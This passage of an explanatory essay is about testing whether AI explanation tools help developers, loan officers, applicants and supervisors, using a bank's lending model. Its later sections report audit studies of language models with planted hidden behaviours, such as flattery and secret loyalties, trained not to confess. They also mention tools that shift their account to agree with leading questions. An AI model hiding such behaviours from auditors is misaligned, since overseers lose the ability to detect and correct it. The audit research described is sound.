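Choosing a threshold is difficult because 0.7 on a computed scale has no obvious meaning. A threshold stated in terms of the task is easier to defend. For instance, when a refusal letter lists a change that would reverse the decision, the bank could require that the model approve the changed application in at least 99 of 100 reruns.

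### Task, comparison and outcome

Weights and thresholds concern the explanation itself. To find out whether the explanation meets a need, the bank has to test whether people do a task worse without it. The test requires a realistic task, a comparison group that has everything except the explanation, and an outcome that someone can check. Mansi and colleagues likewise advise designers to state which action they expect a piece of information to prompt, then check whether users take that action.

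| Stakeholder | Task | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find a planted bug | Same model and data, no explanations | Bugs found; sound models wrongly rejected |
| Professional user | Decide cases with advice that is sometimes wrong | Advice alone | Wrong advice rejected; right advice kept |
| Affected person | Spot an error in the record, or choose a step to take | Decision alone | Errors found; steps that reverse the decision |
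| Oversight body | Work out which systems break a rule | Same access, no explanations | Breaches found; false accusations |

### A bug the developer doesn't know about

Kaur and colleagues planted problems in a dataset, but all 11 of their participants had an explanation tool, so the study couldn't show whether the tools helped. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess dog-breed image classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal unrelated to the dog. The researchers warned only half of the participants that such signals might be present. Some participants saw only a model's predictions, which provided the comparison missing from the earlier study, while the others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. Participants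 rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for use.

| Median rating | No explanation | Heatmap | Concept scores | Influential training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Defective model, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defective model, with warning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea the user has defined, such as stripes. When participants also received a warning, these scores lowered the median rating for defective models from 3 to 2. Participants clearly rejected those models only in this condition.

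A bank that copies this design should therefore not tell its engineers what to look for, and it should include sound models as well as defective ones. Influential training examples lowered the rating of defective models from 4 to 3, but they did the same to sound models, so the drop does not show that they helped engineers detect defects.

The bugs should also come from different places, because an explanation that exposes one kind may be useless for finding another. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) sorts bugs by whether they contaminate the training data, the model, or the inputs it receives in use. For the lending model, these could be defaults recorded against the wrong borrowers, parameters that failed to load, and monthly incomes entered in place of annual ones.

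### Advice the professional should reject

Loan officers need to follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and a single accuracy figure can hide a failure at one of these. In the used-car experiment of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations of the overall advice and both assessments. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% compared with 61.8%) because it followed more of the right advice (77.4% compared with 67.8%) and most of the advice was right. But it rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%).

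The test should also record the officer's own answer before she sees the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes, such as keeping a right answer against wrong advice, and in all four the person's first answer differs from the advice. If an officer would have approved the loan anyway, her agreement with the model doesn't show whether she relied on it. But writing down an answer first may make her think harder than she usually would. To check for this, the bank could ask for first answers on only some of the loans and compare her final decisions on those with her decisions on the rest.

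Wrong advice is rare, which makes the test large. Suppose officers reject 40% of it without explanations, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. A standard formula gives the number of wrong recommendations needed in each condition:

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.45}{(0.55 - 0.40)^2} \approx 170$$

If the model is wrong about one loan in ten, the test needs 1,700 loans per condition, and more if decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. The bank can save time by including a larger share of loans that the model gets wrong, but officers who often see bad advice may become warier of the model than they would be at work.

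Most published experiments avoid this expense by testing people other than the stakeholders. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Twenty of the studies used novices. The measures varied so much that the results are hard to compare. Raees and Papangelis also warn that ratings of trust don't show whether reliance was appropriate.

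### An error to contest or a step to take

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. An explanation that helps people contest a decision may not help them with recourse, so the bank should measure the two separately.

To test whether a refusal letter helps people contest a decision, the bank could give participants the letter and the applicant's own papers. In half the files, the bank's record would contradict the papers, for example by listing a debt of £20,000 when the latest statement shows £12,000. Participants would decide whether to object and write down their grounds. The main outcome is the share of errors they identify. The bank should also count mistaken objections to correct records, because a letter that makes everyone suspicious would otherwise score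 well. Some participants may object to the bank's rules instead of its figures, so reviewers who don't know which letter a participant received should judge each objection on its merits.

*Beyond XAI* (2023) points out that explanations meant to help people contest decisions need a well-defined decision context, which simplified tasks often lack. Participants would have to know what they may challenge, who will review the challenge and what evidence counts, because otherwise the test would only measure how well they spot errors.

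To test explanations meant for recourse, participants would learn what the applicant can realistically do and then choose a plan for her. In the earlier example, she could raise her income by at most £5,000. A participant succeeds by choosing a plan in which she earns £5,000 more and pays off £5,400 of debt, because the model approves the new application. A participant who chooses a plan in which she earns £15,000 more fails because she can't raise her income that much, even though the model would approve that application too.

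The comparison group would get the decision without reasons. Where the law requires reasons, the bank can do this only by asking participants to work from an invented applicant's papers. These participants have less at stake than real applicants and can't draw on memories of their own finances, such as repaying a loan last month. A later trial with real applicants could compare the bank's current letter with a new one, if both are lawful.

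### A breach the supervisor has to find

As a test, a supervisor could be given several lending models, some of which secretly penalise certain postcodes, and asked which ones break the rules. *Pando* (2026) shows how to measure fairly whether an interpretability tool helps with this kind of task. Software agents try to predict the decisions of language models that follow planted rules. Every agent sees the same ten inputs and the model's answers to them, and some also get the tool's output for those ten. Any difference in their success must then come from the tool rather than from a better choice of inputs.

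The test has to include the supervisor, who may draw a wrong conclusion from good evidence. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, in 56 language models, which they also trained not to confess. An investigating agent, itself a language model, then examined each one 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. Some tools that produced accurate evidence when tested alone didn't help the agent. It used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to work out what the evidence meant, and human supervisors could fail in the same ways.

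The agent could make ten guesses per run, and one right guess counted as success. A supervisor can't accuse a bank of ten offences in the hope that one is real, so a test for supervisors has to count false accusations.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 flawed copies, each with one planted fault, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times with access only to its predictions. It found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on the original models.

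Suppose 5 of 100 supervised models contain a breach. At those rates, the auditor would flag all 5 and about 83 of the 95 sound models. Most of its reports had some basis, since many described real but tiny steps in a model's output. It also nearly always listed the planted fault first. If the supervisor ran each flagged model to check only the first problem listed, about 24 sound models would remain under suspicion.

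Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script, which found all 24 faults. The comparison favoured the script because they knew which kinds of fault to look for when they wrote it, although the language model's prompt had named the same three kinds. A supervisor considering a new tool should compare it with the best routine check available as well as with no tool.

### What an exchange adds to the test

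A test of a conversational tool also needs a group that gets the best fixed explanation the organisation can write, to separate the benefit of the conversation from the benefit of the facts in it.

Users will also take different paths through the conversation. Testers should let them ask what they like and include everyone who had access to the tool in the analysis, even those who asked nothing. Analysing only the people who used it may measure their motivation rather than the tool's effect. In a study by He and colleagues, participants couldn't leave a scripted conversation until they had seen at least two kinds of explanation. This ensured that they used the tool, but it couldn't show whether they would have chosen to.

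Even a large trial will cover only a few of the possible paths. Developers can use a language model to generate many more questions and follow-ups, then check the answers by running the lending model. The three most successful tools in *AuditBench* similarly used a second language model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

Developers should also ask the same question many times. If a tool gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, three repetitions have only a 14% chance of revealing it, while 30 have a 79% chance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses to each prompt in *Would this change your answer?*, a study of why language models behave unexpectedly. One model misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed two parameters, which didn't change what the code did, the model made the mistake in only one of 30. An applicant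 who writes "turned down" instead of "refused" might also get a different explanation.

Two answers can seem to conflict when both are true. The tool might tell an applicant that debt was the main reason for her refusal, then that paying off £2,000 wouldn't help, and both are true if £2,000 isn't enough. A tool can also give the same false reason every time, so developers need to compare each answer with the lending model as well as with the other answers. They should also ask leading questions, such as "It was my age, wasn't it?", to see whether the tool changes its account to agree with the user.

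The test should also measure how long decisions take. In He and colleagues' experiment, the language-model agent added about four minutes per loan. To account for this, a bank could give both groups the same number of hours and count correct decisions, or let the group with the fixed explanation spend those extra minutes checking documents.

All these results can become outdated if the bank retrains the lending model or the supplier replaces the language model that explains it. Developers can keep a set of test conversations and rerun them after each update. They should check which answers changed as well as the total score, because an update can introduce new mistakes even while it improves the tool overall. When the changes affect answers that people act on, the bank should repeat the test with people too.

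### Whether the results carry over

Critics can object that such tests show only how certain people did with certain planted faults, and the evidence partly supports them. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a language model's internal activity, all of which had helped investigators in earlier tests with planted behaviours. None of the tools improved predictions of how changing a prompt would affect behaviours that had arisen naturally. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours leave unusual traces, while a natural one may depend on an ordinary phrase in the prompt. The task also differed from the earlier tests, so planting may not fully explain the difference in results.

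How researchers plant a fault also affects how well a tool finds it. In *AuditBench*, the best tool did very well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. The one fault that GPT-6 Astra missed in the stroke models was the smallest of its kind. A bank that plants only large, obvious bugs will therefore overestimate how well its tools work.

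This is a good reason to distrust a general claim that a method "helps developers". It matters less when a bank tests its own officers on its own loans to decide whether to give them a particular tool, because the result only has to hold for the same officers and similar loans next year. The bank can make that more likely by using faults that really occurred, such as the debt records it updated only once a quarter, and by testing on kinds of fault that the tool's designers haven't seen.

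The bank also learns more from a tool's failures than from its successes. *Pando* argues, about its own simplified models, that a method that performs poorly when the rule is simple and the conditions are favourable is unlikely to work in a real audit. If a tool succeeds under those conditions, the bank still needs to test it under harder ones.

The bank can check whether a success in the trial carries over to the officers' ordinary work by adding a few wrong recommendations to that work and correcting them before any applicant receives a decision. If officers rejected 55% of the wrong recommendations in the trial but reject only 30% in their ordinary work, the bank should plan for 30%.
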